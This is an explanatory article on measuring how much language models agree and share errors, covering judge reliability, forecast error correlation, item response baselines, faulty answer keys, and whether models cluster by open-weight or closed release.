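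Averaged over the 13 measures, 34% of the variation in scores came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on, 33% from some models scoring higher than others overall, and 32% from models reacting differently to particular transcripts. These shares give ICCs of about 0.34 for absolute agreement and 0.52 for consistency. A typical score depended about as much on the choice of model as on the company, so a study that compares one model's scores with a fixed threshold, or with another model's scores, is less reliable than one that only ranks companies.

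The models didn't agree more when they were more confident. When both models in a pair were at least as confident as usual, their average correlation was 0.48, slightly lower than across all transcripts. Newer frontier models disagreed less, but a substantial gap remained.

### Correcting for unsteady scores

Unsteadiness limits the correlation between two models' scores, just as it limits how often their labels match. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by that limit:

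corrected correlation = correlation between A and B / √(A's correlation with itself × B's correlation with itself)

A model's correlation with itself is the correlation between two of its runs on the same items. If models A and B correlate at 0.72 and each correlates with itself at 0.80, their correlation corrected for noise is 0.72 / 0.80, or 0.90. Most of the apparent difference between the models would then be noise.

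If the estimates of self-correlation are too low, the corrected figure is too high and can exceed 1. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the correction to people's questionnaire scores, caps such values at 1 and warns about estimates from scales with only two questions.

Correcting for noise makes little difference for some models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same outputs three times at temperature zero, and 94% of its scores were identical in all three runs. The ICC between runs was 0.98, but Haiku's rank correlation with a second judge was only 0.60. Noise alone could explain a correlation that low only if the second judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.37 between its own runs. If the second judge is more consistent than that, the two judges disagree about how to rank some outputs even after accounting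 for noise.

Other scores vary too much from run to run for a comparison between models to mean much. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) had GPT-4o and two Gemini models repeatedly rate recorded call-centre conversations for the callers' emotions and other states. Only 31 of 213 metrics met their reliability criteria. Some metrics that were unstable for a single conversation were still usable when averaged over many.

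A self-correlation from identical prompts also doesn't measure the effect of wording. When Ledingham and colleagues had Sonnet score 5,623 tasks twice with the same prompt, the two scores were within 0.1 of each other for 95% of tasks. After they removed the numerical bands from the scoring guide, only 86% of the new scores were within 0.1 of the originals, and the average score fell by 13%.

The corrected correlation estimates how similar two models' typical scores are. If a user asks each model only once, the uncorrected correlation better describes the agreement they will see, because single answers include noise.

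### Distance between two probability forecasts

A gap of 30 percentage points between two forecasts can matter more when one of them is close to 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 80% both leave room for either outcome. Forecasts of 69% and 99% are just as far apart, but the 99% forecast implies that the event is almost certain.

Jensen-Shannon divergence takes this into account. For two forecasts p and q, each a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes, the calculation starts with their average, m:

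divergence = ½ × sum of p × ln(p / m) + ½ × sum of q × ln(q / m)

The sums run over the possible outcomes. The divergence is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. It is 0 for identical forecasts and has a maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when no outcome has a probability above zero in both forecasts. Forecasts of 50% and 80% have a divergence of 0.051 nats, while forecasts of 69% and 99%, also 30 percentage points apart, have a divergence of 0.102, twice as much. The formula also works for events with more than two outcomes, such as a football match that can end in a draw.

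### Why forecasting errors correlate

Correlation between two models' predictions differs from correlation between their errors. For a yes/no question, the signed error is the predicted probability minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. A forecast of 70% has an error of −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it doesn't.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' signed errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. Because some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions that all three models got right with more than 95% confidence, and the average correlation was 0.78.

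Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise", and that consulting all three is equivalent to consulting about 1.3 independent forecasters. For comparison, the paper cites earlier research in which human forecasters' errors typically correlated at 0.1 to 0.3.

The correlation alone does not support this conclusion, because every forecaster's error on a question contains the same unpredictable outcome. A calculation that is not in Spiro's paper shows how large the effect can be. Suppose every question has a true chance of 0.5, and two forecasters each answer 0.35 or 0.65 by tossing their own coin. Their predictions have nothing to do with each other. Each forecaster's noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, and so a variance of 0.0225. The outcomes have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and this part is common to both errors:

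error correlation = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0225) = 0.25 / 0.2725 = 0.92

Two forecasters who share no mistakes would thus have a higher error correlation than any pair in Spiro's study. If one copied the other, the correlation would rise only from 0.92 to 1. It would also be 1 for two perfect forecasters who both answered 0.5 every time, so skill can also produce a high error correlation.

The correlation between predictions has a different weakness when some events are more likely than others. Suppose the true probability is 0.25 for half the questions and 0.75 for the other half, and each forecaster's prediction is again 0.15 too high or too low at random.

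| True chances | Correlation of predictions | Correlation of errors | Correlation of departures from the true chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every question | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 0.25 for half, 0.75 for half | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0 |

In the second case, the predictions correlate because both forecasters can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Only the last column shows that their mistakes are unrelated.

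The true probabilities for real questions are unknown, but a good benchmark can stand in for them. Spiro reports Brier scores, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, for the models and for Metaculus's crowd of human forecasters. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The crowd scored 0.084 and the models 0.161 to 0.183. If the crowd's forecasts exactly matched the true probabilities, its entire 0.084 would come from unpredictable outcomes, and each model's squared error would include the same amount. The variance of the models' errors was about 0.16 after subtracting each model's average bias, so the outcomes alone would produce an error correlation of roughly 0.52.

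The observed 0.77 is well above that. By the same arithmetic, the rest of the models' errors correlate at roughly (0.77 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. If the crowd's forecasts were imperfect, the outcomes explain less of the correlation and the models share more error. If the crowd had news that the models lacked, some of the shared error comes from missing information rather than bad judgement. Still, a correlation of 0.5 suggests that the models make many of the same mistakes but also many of their own.

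All three models in Spiro's data also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The error correlation doesn't measure this shared bias, because the formula subtracts each model's average error.

The figure of 1.3 independent forecasters has the same problem as the correlation it comes from. The usual formula counts the randomness of the outcome as error that better forecasting could have removed. For the two forecasters in the coin-toss example, it gives 2 / (1 + 0.92), or 1.04, which implies that the second adds almost nothing, even though averaging their forecasts would halve the variance of their noise.

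Three comparisons would be more informative than the raw error correlation. Researchers could subtract the crowd's forecast from each model's forecast on every question and correlate the differences. They could also calculate the error correlation between individual people on the same 568 questions. Those people would share the outcomes too, so their errors would probably correlate more strongly than the 0.1 to 0.3 in the research that Spiro cites. Finally, researchers could compare pairs of models on the same questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) does this with squared errors and reports a stronger correlation among Claude models than between Claude and Qwen models.

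### Forecasts of the 2026 World Cup

A model asked about a past event may already have seen the answer. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by recording forecasts for all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before kick-off. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win.

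The predictions correlated at 0.943 on average, with individual pairs ranging from 0.903 to 0.984. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.0044 nats, slightly less than the divergence between forecasts of 45% and 55% on a yes/no question. The divergence was almost the same with web access (0.0043) as without it (0.0045), so the models did not need to find the same news and betting odds online to reach similar forecasts.

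Averaging the seven forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 compared with the average model. The individual models scored between 0.506 and 0.546, on a version of the scale where giving all three results equal chances scores 0.667. The averaged forecast scored better than four of the models and worse than three, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

The gain is small because the forecasts are close together. For Brier scores, the gain over the average member equals the average squared distance between the members' forecasts and their mean, whatever the outcomes. With three possible results, a gain of 0.0047 means the models' probabilities typically differed from the group average by about four percentage points.

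Models can make similar forecasts without sharing mistakes, because forecasts close to the best available estimate are also close to one another. With web access and two hours before kick-off, Gemini had a Brier score of 0.497, compared with 0.498 for the bookmakers' closing odds. The correlation of 0.943 therefore doesn't measure how far the models share mistakes. To measure that, a researcher would need to subtract the bookmakers' probabilities from each model's and correlate the differences.

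The same caution applies to the most conspicuous shared error in the study. Before the tournament, Schröder and colleagues asked each model to pick the 12 group winners under four combinations of prompt and web access, which produced 28 sets of picks. All 28 had Portugal winning Group K, but Colombia won it. The models may all have misjudged Colombia, but if Portugal was the most likely winner, 28 independent and well-informed forecasters would also have picked it. Across all groups, 91% of the picks were correct. The models agreed less about the champion, with France picked in 18 of the 28 sets and Spain, which won, in five.

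## How much agreement independent models would show

Suppose a test has 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones. Two models each get 98% of the easy questions and 62% of the hard ones right, so both are 80% accurate overall. Their errors are independent within each half, so when one model misses a hard question, the other still has a 38% chance of missing it.

| | Questions | Errors by each model | Expected errors in common |
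|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Hard | 500 | 190 | 72.2 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 72.4 |

A researcher who knew only the overall accuracies would expect the two models to share 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 40, errors. They share about 72, only because the same half of the test is hard for both. The phi coefficient between their right/wrong marks is (0.0724 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.20, and their error consistency is also 0.20.

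The claim that models agree too much therefore needs an explicit baseline for how much two unrelated models would agree. Suppose another pair has the same accuracy on each half but shares 90 errors. That is 50 more than expected from accuracy alone, and about 18 more than expected from accuracy and difficulty together. A user deciding whether to trust matching answers still needs the full count of 90. The figure of 18 is more useful for finding out whether the two models are related, because unrelated models with these accuracies would share about 72 errors anyway.

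Questions on real tests vary at least this much. Kim and colleagues used HELM, a 71-model leaderboard run by Stanford. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* shows a sample of its questions, and the share of models that answered them correctly ranges from 0% to 99%. Nearly every model correctly answered a question about monopolistic competition, but only 23% matched the answer key on a question about which subatomic particle is the most massive. No model matched the key on a question about signature requirements for election candidates, and five of the six answers shown were the same wrong option.

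Some wrong options are also more tempting than others. If two models independently pick the most tempting wrong option 75% of the time and the other two 12.5% each, they will match on 59% of the questions they both miss, close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on HELM. An option may be tempting because of the question's wording or because every developer trained on the same misleading texts, and we can't distinguish these causes from the answers alone.

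Rejecting random guessing is therefore a weak result, even when the test statistic is large. Bradley measured how many standard deviations the error agreement between pairs of models was above the level expected from random guessing. Across 37 models, the lowest score for any pair was 2.97 and the median was 13.15. But the median pair shared about 4,600 errors, and at that sample size a score of 13 means matching only about six percentage points more often than chance.

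### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, provides a baseline that includes difficulty. In the version most relevant here, each model has one number for ability and each question has two numbers of its own:

chance that model j gets question i right = Φ(aᵢ × θⱼ + bᵢ)

θⱼ is the model's ability, and bᵢ is the question's easiness. The discrimination, aᵢ, sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%.

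The two models in the example could both have an ability of 1. With a discrimination of 1, an easy question would have b = 1.05 and a hard one b = −0.69, which gives success rates of 98% and 62%. A stronger model with an ability of 1.5 would get more than 99% of the easy questions right and 79% of the hard ones.

This baseline assumes that models err independently once ability and difficulty are known. To measure excess agreement, a researcher estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the table of marks, then subtracts the fitted probability of a right answer from the actual mark (1 for right, 0 for wrong). On a hard question with a fitted probability of 0.62, a right answer leaves a residual of 0.38 and a wrong one leaves −0.62. The correlation between two models' residuals is their excess correlation. It is 0 in the example and 0.14 for the pair that shares 90 errors,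 whose phi is 0.31.

### The leaderboards with difficulty included

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this baseline to the two leaderboards behind the earlier findings. In their field, monoculture means that many decisions depend on the same model or on models that behave alike. They released the paper in March and revised it in October. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues, whose baseline the new paper questions.

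Jo and colleagues compared four baselines on two datasets. The HELM dataset has 72 models and 14,042 questions. The other has 451 models and 11,994 questions, and comes from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing open-weight models. The first baseline was the random choice among wrong options that Kim and colleagues used, and the second was the expected agreement in CAPA. The other two were item response models, one with only model ability and one with both model ability and question difficulty.

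Excess correlation was much lower when the baseline included difficulty than under any of the other three baselines. For some model pairs, it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. To allow a fair comparison with the earlier measures, Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, which a model could correctly choose or correctly reject. They got similar results when they scored each question once as right or wrong.

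The ranking of pairs from most to least similar stayed fairly stable. Finding clusters depends more on this ranking than on the overall level of agreement. A claim such as "models agree twice as much as they should" is much less robust, because the expected level of agreement depends on the baseline.

Estimating difficulty from the same marks makes the residuals on each question nearly cancel out across the models, so the average correlation over all pairs has to be close to −1/(m − 1), where m is the number of models, however much the models have in common. For HELM's 72 models that is about −0.01, so the slightly negative values don't mean that those models avoid each other's mistakes. This baseline can show that some pairs agree more than others, but it can't show whether language models as a whole agree too much, because when every model makes the same mistake, the baseline counts the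 question as hard.

### OpenAI's models, alone and in company

The residuals cancel most in small groups of models. If question difficulty is estimated from the answers of only two equally able models, the fitted probability is near 1 where both are right and near 0 where both are wrong, so those questions leave almost no residual. Where only one is right, the fitted probability is 0.5, so one residual is +0.5 and the other is −0.5. The excess correlation is therefore close to −1, even if the models differ on only a handful of questions.

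Jo and colleagues found a milder version of this when they analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM. The models appeared unrelated, although they probably share much of their design and training. As Jo and colleagues added other developers' models and re-estimated question difficulty, the excess correlation among the OpenAI models rose, even though their answers had not changed. The added models correctly answered some questions that OpenAI's models tended to miss, so those questions no longer looked hard for every model.

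The estimated difficulties changed as this explanation predicts. Many questions looked either very easy or very hard when the data included only OpenAI's models, but the estimates spread out when the models were more varied.

In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues trained simpler models of their own. The task, ACSIncome, is to predict from US census survey data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, looked unrelated when the analysis included no other kind of model. Their excess correlation rose after the researchers added logistic regressions and then small neural networks, and rose again when they added 25 artificial models, each with its own fixed chance of being right, regardless of the person.

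Jo and colleagues also prove a result about when such estimates are stable. In simplified form,

error in the estimated abilities and difficulties ≤ C × ε / √h

Here ε is how far the fitted probabilities may be off, C is a constant, and h measures how much the models and questions vary along the dimension where they vary least. Quadrupling h halves the limit on the error. Adding near-copies of one model barely increases h unless they vary along that dimension.

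Using diverse models makes the estimates steadier, but it doesn't establish a single true amount of excess agreement. The artificial models are diverse, and they raised the correlation among the random forests, but nobody would use them as a second opinion. Scores for OpenAI's models from two studies are comparable only if both studies estimated difficulty from similar sets of models and questions.

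### A baseline can explain everything

If the baseline should account for question difficulty, it might also need to account for other differences between questions, such as subject, since some models may be better at mathematics and others at law. Item response models can represent this by giving each model several abilities and each question a separate discrimination for each ability. With enough abilities, though, the baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

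Jo and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. If model A gets a question right and models B and C get it wrong, the baseline can assign them success probabilities of 1, 0 and 0 on that question. Their results are then technically independent, because each one is certain once the question is fixed. With m models there are at most 2ᵐ patterns of right and wrong, so 2ᵐ types of question are enough to reproduce any set of results. Even two identical models would count as independent under this baseline.

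They also raised the number of abilities in steps from 1 to 64 on both leaderboards, and the average size of the residual correlations fell towards zero. This is unsurprising at the upper end for HELM, because 64 abilities is almost one for each model.

Researchers usually keep a statistical model from becoming too flexible by testing its predictions on answers that were held back. This would catch abilities that fit only noise, but it would miss an "ability" that really separates descendants of Llama from descendants of Qwen, which would predict held-back answers well because related models do behave alike. Including it in the baseline would remove the agreement that a study of lineage is meant to measure. A researcher therefore has to decide from outside knowledge which shared traits count as ordinary competence.

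### What the second ability turned out to be

Jo and colleagues examined what a baseline accounts for, using a statistical model that gives each language model two abilities. On HELM, the language models lay almost along a single line that followed overall accuracy, and little other structure remained. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they formed separate clusters that had little to do with overall accuracy.

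The models appeared to cluster by who contributed them or how they were developed. Jo and colleagues also checked whether the clusters were groups of specialists, such as models tuned for mathematics, but the models' accuracy on each type of question did not support this. They caution that other factors may also play a part.

The makeup of the leaderboard may have made these clusters more prominent. Kim and colleagues also had 451 usable models in their Hugging Face sample, but cut it to 349 by keeping at most five from any individual who fine-tuned other people's models, to stop prolific contributors from dominating. Jo and colleagues apparently applied no such limit, since their total is 451. Models from the same contributor also often share a base model. For example, the smaller sample includes five models called Homer from the contributor newsbang, all with 7.62 billion parameters and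 the Qwen2 architecture. If those five cluster together, the cause could be newsbang's fine-tuning or the Qwen model they were built on.

Jo and colleagues suggest that HELM shows less structure because its models are closed and likely to share training methods, while open models vary more in design. They describe HELM as primarily closed in the March version of their paper, and in the revision they call it mixed in one place and only closed in another. But 41 of the 71 models that Kim and colleagues list are open-weight, including ten from Meta, eight from Alibaba's Qwen family and six from Mistral. The other 30 are closed, mostly from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Jo and colleagues used one more model, which can't change the majority.

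Another possible explanation for HELM's simpler structure is therefore its wide spread of accuracy, from 29% for the first OLMo 7B to 88% for the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When models differ that much in overall ability, one dimension will account for most of the variation. The Hugging Face models span a narrower range because Kim and colleagues drew them from the 500 most accurate of 2,041, and fine-tuned variants of a few base models make up much of the list. Either way, the contrast between the leaderboards is not evidence that closed models are more alike than open-weight ones.

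### When every model rejects the same person

If every bank or employer uses similar models to judge applicants, the models may share errors, and a person whom one wrongly rejects may be rejected by the others too. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested this concern against the opposite one, model multiplicity, in which equally accurate models differ so much that a person's result depends arbitrarily on which one is used.

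The study tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The open models ranged from 1 billion to 141 billion parameters, and the rest were leading commercial systems. The code, in socialfoundations' *Monoculture and Multiplicity*, includes the income task from the random forest experiment, which gives ten facts about each person, such as age, occupation and schooling. The comparison includes only models whose accuracy is within five percentage points of the best, so differences in ability can't account for much of the agreement or disagreement, though it doesn't adjust for difficult cases.

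The results lay between the two extremes. The models made similar predictions, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Changing the prompt also made a single model's predictions vary somewhat.

Calling an outcome "rare" also requires a baseline, and the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues provides reference points. Each simulated employer used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview, compared with 75% if all 20 used the same ranking. When each employer picked a language model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview.

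Some employers will have picked the same model. If they chose at random from the 20 models in the study, they would use about 13 different ones on average, and independent rankings would leave about 3% of applicants without an interview. The observed 20% is well above that, but random ranking is a poor standard because twenty good, unrelated judges would also turn down many of the same weak applicants. The harm is in suitable people being rejected by every employer, and counting them requires a reliable measure of who is suitable.

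These findings don't conflict with those of Gorecki and Hardt. The chance that every model rejects a person falls as the number of different models grows and as each model accepts more people, so two studies can find the same similarity between models but very different rates of exclusion.

### Wrong keys and missing answers

Faulty answer keys can make models that err independently appear to share errors. Suppose two models each answer 95% of 1,000 four-option questions correctly and err independently, but the key is wrong on 20 of the questions. On most of those 20, both models give the true answer and are marked wrong.

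| | Correct key | Wrong key on 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in common | 2.5 | 22 |
| Phi | 0 | 0.27 |
| Error agreement | 33% | 87% |

An error rate of 2% in a test's answer key is enough to make two independent models look closely related. Faulty keys affect accurate models most because these models share few real errors, so some of the high error agreement among them could come from the tests rather than from the models.

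All 37 models in Bradley's data answered the same 160 questions wrong. If they had picked wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one on a typical question. The actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%, so on the median question about 60% of the models chose the same wrong option. Nearly all of the seven near-unanimous questions were flawed, but they are at the top of this range and don't show how often the answer keys are faulty for the rest. *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability* describes label errors in benchmarks as pervasive and proposes "platinum benchmarks", which are carefully curated to remove errors and ambiguous questions.

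Adding difficulty to the baseline hides this problem without solving it. A question with a wrong key looks like a very hard question, so the baseline counts the false shared errors as expected. The same statistical model is more useful for finding these questions, through its discrimination number, aᵢ. Stronger models do better on sound questions but often do worse on those with a wrong key, which makes aᵢ negative. A researcher can check the questions with negative values by hand.

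A missing answer can also be counted as a mistake. The Stanford sample marks two Gemini 1.5 models wrong on a question about how Judaism regards sexuality, but records no chosen option for either. A safety filter may have blocked the responses. If so, the two models share a filter, but we still can't tell whether they would have made the same mistake. Closed systems often come with such filters, so counting blanks as errors could make closed models from one developer look more alike than they are.

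### Choices to make before comparing models

A researcher who chooses the baseline and the set of models after seeing the results can find almost any amount of excess agreement. The baseline should depend on the study's purpose. A study of how often matching answers are wrong needs the plain count of shared errors. A study of whether two models are related needs a baseline that accounts for question difficulty, and that baseline should include further abilities only if the researcher can say what they represent. Reporting results under both an accuracy baseline and a difficulty baseline lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on the choice of baseline.

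Researchers should preferably estimate a question's difficulty using answers from outside the group they are studying. To test whether OpenAI's models are unusually alike, they could use other developers' models, so that a question doesn't count as hard just because OpenAI's models make the same mistake on it. To test whether all language models are too alike, they would have to use people's answers. They must then choose which people, because a question that is hard for students may be easy for specialists.

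Unequal group sizes can distort a comparison of open-weight and closed models if difficulty is measured as the average over all models. Suppose HELM's 41 open-weight models share some errors, and its 30 closed models share different errors of equal strength. The open-weight group has more influence on the average, so more of its shared error is counted as difficulty. By a simple linear calculation, the covariance left after removing difficulty would be (41/30)², or almost 1.9, times as large within the closed group as within the open-weight group. The closed models would look like the tighter cluster only because there are fewer of them. Giving the two groups equal weight in the average removes the distortion.

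The researcher should also decide how many variants of one base model to include, how to treat blank answers, and which questions to check for errors in the answer key. The check has to include some questions on which models disagree, as well as those where they agree on an answer that differs from the key. Otherwise, the corrections will remove only shared errors and make the models look more independent than they are.

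## Whether models cluster by open-weight or closed release

Researchers usually use hierarchical clustering to find groups in a table of pairwise scores. It joins the most similar models first and continues until all are on one tree. Suppose A and B are closed models with a kappa of 0.70, and C and D are open-weight models with a kappa of 0.60. The four pairs that mix release types have an average kappa of 0.50.

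| Pair | Kappa | Distance (1 − kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (both closed) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| C and D (both open-weight) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A and C | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| B and C | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| A and D | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| B and D | 0.46 | 0.54 |

### From scores to a tree

A and B are the closest pair, so they join first, at a distance of 0.30. A rule called the linkage then determines the distance from this group to each remaining model. Average linkage uses the mean of the distances from A and B, which is 0.47 for C and 0.53 for D. C and D are closer to each other, at 0.40, so they join next. The two groups join last, at 0.50, the mean of the four distances between their members.

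A dendrogram shows these joins as a tree, in which the height of each join is its distance. Cutting the tree at any height between 0.40 and 0.50 leaves two clusters, one of closed models and one of open-weight models.

Other linkages change the heights. Single linkage uses the closest members of two groups and puts the last join at 0.46, while complete linkage uses the farthest members and puts it at 0.54. Ward's method works with squared distances and always makes the join that adds least to the spread inside the clusters. It finds the same two groups here but joins them at 0.61. That is 0.21 higher than the join before it, compared with 0.10 under average linkage, so the split between release types looks twice as wide even though the kappas are the same.

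### Testing a split

Hierarchical clustering produces a tree even from random scores, so a researcher needs to check whether a split would still appear with different questions. One way is to resample the questions. From a test of 200 questions, the researcher draws 200 at random, allowing repeats, then recalculates the kappas and rebuilds the tree. After many rounds, the share of trees that contain the split measures its stability.

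The split in the example would be unreliable on a test of only 200 questions. With two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.60 would have a standard error of about 0.06. C's kappa with D is only 0.07 higher than its average kappa with A and B, so C would join the closed models first in some of the resampled trees.

A stable split may still have nothing to do with release type. To test the connection, the researcher keeps the kappas fixed and shuffles the labels "open-weight" and "closed" among the models. In the example, pairs of the same release type average 0.65, 0.15 above the mixed pairs. There are only three ways to divide four models into two pairs, so the true labels would give the largest difference one time in three by luck. Four models therefore can't provide strong evidence, however clearly the tree separates them. With five models of each type, there are 126 possible divisions,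 and the chance falls to 1 in 126.

Models from the same developer complicate this test because they tend to agree with each other and usually have the same release type. If a study has eight closed models from two developers, shuffling the labels model by model treats them as eight independent sources of evidence when there are only two. Shuffling the labels among whole developers is safer.

### The trees of 2024

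Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed their method from population genetics. They collected lines from mathematics and coding tests, cut each one off partway, and had 111 open models and 45 closed ones continue the text. For each model, they settled on 128 of these fragments and 32 samples per fragment, and compared the first four characters of the continuations:

similarity = sum of p₁ × p₂ / √(sum of p₁² × sum of p₂²)

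Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two models' samples that begin with a given four characters, and the sums run over all fragments and continuations. The distance between two models is the negative logarithm of their similarity. The researchers then used neighbour joining, which arranges models on a tree so that the path between any two roughly matches their distance. When they checked the method on five descendants of Mistral 7B with known ancestry, the tree had the right shape.

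Yax and colleagues accessed most of the closed models differently from the open ones. All 111 open models and 14 of the closed models received the bare fragment and continued it. The other 31 closed models were accessed through chat services, which wrap the fragment in extra markers. A chat model might begin with "Sure" where the same network, given the bare text, would have continued the equation. On a single tree, that difference could look like a gap between open and closed models, so they drew a separate tree for each kind of access.

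The tree of models that received bare text is therefore the fairer test, and the closed models in it did not form a separate cluster. OpenAI's ada, babbage and curie were near the open models OPT, Pythia and one version of Falcon, which were all trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was closer to a fine-tuned relative of Qwen. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom each formed a clear cluster. This is early evidence that models group by family rather than release type, although all 14 closed models came from OpenAI, and similar continuations don't necessarily mean similar mistakes.

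Seven months later, Bradley reached a different result by analyzing the models' wrong answers. Ward's method divided the 37 models on MMLU-Pro mainly into proprietary and open groups, with Meta's Llama models in the open group. Within these groups, Anthropic's models formed one cluster, and the larger and smaller Llama models formed two more. Mathstral 7B, from the French company Mistral, joined the smaller Llamas, which suggests that size or ability mattered as well as developer.

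The division was less clear under average linkage. In that tree, the proprietary models also varied much more than the open ones, which Bradley suggests could come from more varied training data. He recommends reading the trees qualitatively because the choice of method strongly affects them.

His similarity measure, a z-score that counts standard deviations above random guessing, may also have contributed to the division:

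z = (match rate − chance rate) × √(shared errors) / √(chance rate × (1 − chance rate))

For a given match rate, the z-score rises with the square root of the number of shared errors, so pairs that miss more questions together score higher. In Bradley's data, one pair shared as few as 994 errors, and the median pair shared about 4,600. If two pairs with these error counts both matched 10 percentage points more often than chance on ten-option questions, the first would have a z-score of 10 and the second a z-score of 22.

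Weaker models share more errors, so they can look more similar to one another than stronger models do. If the proprietary models were mostly more accurate, as was common in 2024, the z-score alone could make the open models look like a tight group and the proprietary ones look diverse. Clustering on error agreement, which is a rate, would remove this effect.

The open-weight model Llama 3 70B Instruct was unlike every other model on the list, including its base model and its successor, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Bradley suggests Llama 3 70B Instruct as the best source of a relatively independent answer.

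### Open-weight models on cancer decisions

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides newer support for an open-weight cluster. The researchers tested nine models on 2,005 treatment decisions, most from American cancer guidelines and the rest from published cases of colorectal cancer. A fixed program marked each answer correct, partly correct or incorrect. The researchers report that four of the five open-weight models behave alike and, for three pairs of models, give the share of items on which both models received the same mark.

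| Pair | Same mark |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.6-Plus | 80.1% |
| GLM-5.1 and GLM-5 | 80.0% |
| GLM-5 and Qwen 3.6-Plus | 77.8% |

These figures don't establish a boundary between release types, which would require them to be clearly higher than the figures for the 20 pairs that combine an open-weight model with a closed one. One of the three pairs also consists of two versions of the same developer's model. All three models scored between 31.8% and 32.5% on the guideline questions, so similar ability could account for some of the agreement.

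Sharing a mark is also a loose kind of agreement, since two partly correct answers can recommend different things. All nine models were marked "partly correct" on the same 481 items, correct on another 78, and incorrect on at least 9. Any two models, whether open-weight or closed, therefore received the same mark on at least 28% of the test.

Zhang and colleagues contrast the open-weight cluster with an "aggressive closed-source cluster" that has only two members, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These two models chose to act or refer the patient, rather than request more information, on 27% and 33% of items, respectively. The other seven models did so on 5% to 9%. Those seven include two closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google's two models are in different groups. The rate of unsafe or premature decisions divides the models the same way, at about 21% for GPT-5.5 and Gemini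 3.1 Pro and 4% to 8% for the rest.

The result also depends on whether Qwen 3.6-Plus is open-weight. Zhang and colleagues list it as such, but not every Qwen model has public weights, so a researcher should check whether the exact model tested can be downloaded. If it were closed, two of the three quoted pairs would be evidence of agreement between open-weight and closed models, leaving the two GLMs as the only open-weight pair.

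### Twenty-seven judges

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 17 closed and 10 open-weight models judge whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer or phone. Each model was given the agent's written history and last five screenshots, and labelled the attempt a success or failure. The test covered 1,019 attempts that people had already labelled.

The average kappa was 0.731 for pairs within a family and 0.709 for pairs from different families. The gap of 0.022 equals about 11 extra matching verdicts out of 1,019, while rerunning the same judge with some randomness changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts. Sun and colleagues conclude that family has little influence and that the best judges struggle with the same cases.

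The comparison of open-weight and closed judges uses accuracy rather than kappa, but the averages still limit how large the difference can be. The 27 judges make 351 pairs. If each developer's models count as one family, 62 pairs are within a family, and all 62 match in release type because no developer on the list supplied both open-weight and closed models. The other 289 pairs cross families, and 170 of those combine an open-weight judge with a closed one.

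If judges of the same release type but different families agree no more than judges within a family do, their average kappa is at most 0.731. The 170 mixed pairs must then average at least 0.69 to keep the overall average across families at 0.709. The gap between same-type and mixed pairs is therefore at most about 0.04 on this test, compared with 0.15 in the four-model example.

### Agreement near the ceiling

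When a task is easy, models agree so closely that they can hardly form separate clusters. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?*, van Weesep, Tedoldi and colleagues (2026) had three closed and four open-weight models sort descriptions of laboratory tests by what the test was run on, such as whole cells or isolated molecules. On the main set of 1,097 descriptions, every pair of models had a kappa above 0.9.

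Accuracy accounts for most of that figure. Each model matched the database's label about 95% to 98% of the time, and two models with 96% accuracy and independent errors would have a kappa of about 0.82. Some of the remaining agreement comes from faulty labels. Most models disagreed with the database on 43 descriptions, and on 17 of those they matched the label in a second, more carefully checked database.

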